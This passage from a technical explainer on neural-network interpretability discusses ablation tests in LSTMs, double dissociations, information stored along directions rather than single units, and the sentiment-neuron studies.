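A short-range control task helps to rule out general damage, but not damage to the gates. In the earlier example, silencing one unit lowers another's forget gate from 0.97 to 0.87. After one step, the second unit still holds 87 percent of its value instead of 97, so short-range performance hardly suffers. After twenty steps, it holds 6 percent instead of 54. The network therefore fails the long-range task but still passes the short-range one, just as it would if the silenced unit had stored the memory itself.

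A stronger pattern is the double dissociation, in which removing one unit harms task X but not task Y, and removing another harms Y but not X. If only X were harmed, X might simply be the harder task, but difficulty can't explain why the other removal harms only Y. Units 988 and 776 nearly show this pattern for singular and plural subjects. Mahto and colleagues found a similar pattern when they silenced slow and fast groups of units and tested rare and frequent words.

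Even a double dissociation doesn't show what either unit does. For example, if removing one transistor stopped only Donkey Kong and removing another stopped only Space Invaders, the result would be a perfect double dissociation. Fakhar and Hilgetag add that a double dissociation can't show that the two parts work independently, because it relies on removing one part at a time.

Restoring values gets closer to a unit's function. Researchers can silence a unit during the delay and put back its value from an intact run just before the answer. They can also keep it silenced and hold the gates of all other units at their intact values. The expected results depend on what the unit does:

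| Role of the unit | Its own value put back before the answer | Other units' gates held at intact values | Unit cleared once during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the memory | accuracy recovers | accuracy stays low | accuracy falls |
| Keeps other units' gates in position | accuracy stays low | accuracy recovers | depends on how fast the unit recovers |
| Only helps to produce the answer | accuracy recovers | accuracy stays low | little or no effect |

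These predictions assume that the unit has a single role and that the network has no spare copy. Gate values copied from an intact run can also reveal the answer. The input gate of unit 988 opens for a singular subject and stays shut for a plural one, so copying its values also copies the subject's number. Imposing the copied values only from the word after the subject would avoid the most obvious leak.

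### Information that no single unit holds

All of these tests assume that units are the right parts to remove. A network can also store information in a pattern across many units. Let $s$ be +1 for a singular noun and −1 for a plural one, and let $g$ be +1 for feminine and −1 for masculine. Two units could store both:

$$h_1 = s + g, \qquad h_2 = s - g$$

The sum of the two units is $2s$ and gives the number, while their difference is $2g$ and gives the gender. If researchers set $h_1$ to zero, the sum becomes $s - g$. This has the right sign when $s$ and $g$ differ, but it is zero when they are equal, so the network has to guess. Accuracy falls to 75 percent on both number and gender. Setting $h_2$ to zero instead has the same effect, so each unit appears to be partly responsible for both.

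The network stores number along one direction and gender along another, and neither direction coincides with a unit. Researchers can remove a direction $d$ of length 1 with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

where $h \cdot d$ measures how far the activity extends along $d$. Removing the direction in which both units rise together leaves $h_1 = g$ and $h_2 = -g$. The network then guesses the number and still gets every gender right. Silencing a single unit is the special case in which $d$ points along that unit alone.

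Units can thus mix unrelated information even when there are as many units as things to store. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, this differs from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by using nearly perpendicular directions.

The contrast grows with more units. If 100 units share a direction equally, silencing one removes 1 percent of the signal along it, and silencing ten removes 10 percent. Ablating units would make the memory look widely distributed, even though removing a single direction would erase it. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports such a case. In a range of language models, one direction mostly captures whether a text is positive or negative, and intervening on that direction changes what the models do.

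Ablating a direction also requires a control, because there are infinitely many directions and some carry information the network doesn't need, like those that Wang and Reid removed from Mamba-2's state. One possible control is to ablate random directions along which the activity varies equally strongly.

There is also reason to expect some long-range memory in LSTMs to line up with individual units, because the forget gates multiply each stored value separately. If two units share a direction and their gates stay at 0.99 and 0.90, after 20 steps the first unit keeps 82 percent of its part and the second only 12 percent. The pattern survives intact only if both gates stay equally high or other connections repair it. Storing the value in one unit whose gate stays high is simpler. The same argument applies to Mamba, whose state also decays number by number.

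### The sentiment neuron

The best-known single unit of a recurrent language model is the "sentiment neuron". Radford and colleagues reported in 2017 that an LSTM trained on about 86 million Amazon reviews had developed one unit that strongly predicted whether a review was positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked how much of the information was in that unit. They trained simple classifiers on the network's final state, with all units, without the sentiment neuron, or with that neuron alone. The table gives accuracy in percent:

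| Units the classifier received | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.8 | 87.5 | 91.4 | 92.3 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9 | 87.0 | 90.7 | 91.8 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.5 | 84.5 | 88.3 | 91.5 |

Leaving out the sentiment neuron hardly mattered. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these sets made a better classifier than that neuron alone. The rest of the network clearly contains plenty of information about sentiment.

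Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron from the input of a classifier and trained a new classifier each time. A new classifier can get the same information from the remaining inputs, but this doesn't show that the LSTM could do without the neuron, because the language model itself ran intact. The model might rely entirely on the neuron when it predicts the next piece of text. To test that, researchers would have to silence the neuron while the model runs and check whether its continuations of a glowing review become less positive.

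In another of their tests, adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every text from the Stanford collection reduced accuracy from 91.8 to 52.2 percent. Accuracy on the longer IMDB reviews held up when the word was added once, but fell to 50.3 percent when it was added ten times. A classifier that used the average state over the whole text instead of the final state lost little accuracy. So the final state depends very strongly on the last few words, and a unit that predicts a review's sentiment may mostly reflect the latest opinion in it.

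### Selective units and important units

The sentiment neuron attracted attention because it responds selectively, but in the image classifiers that Morcos and colleagues studied, selective units were often no more important than others. In networks that recognized handwritten digits, a unit's preference for one class correlated only weakly (0.095) with the damage from silencing it.

Replies to this result depend on how researchers measure the damage. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* measured it class by class and also compared single units with random directions. To ablate a random direction, it rotated the network's activity, silenced one direction and rotated the activity back. Single units were more specialized than random directions, but the two differed little in their effect on overall accuracy.

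*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reviews the conflicting studies, including Donnelly and Roegiest's, and suggests that they may disagree because they relied on ablating single units. Removing several units together sometimes reverses the conclusion.

The rotation test would also suit the memory studies. The English number units stand out among 1,300 units, but researchers haven't compared them with random directions in the same layer. If removing a direction that mixes unit 776 with many others did as much damage as silencing 776, there would be much less reason to treat the unit as special. If the damage instead fell in proportion to the direction's share of 776, the unit would be the right part to remove.
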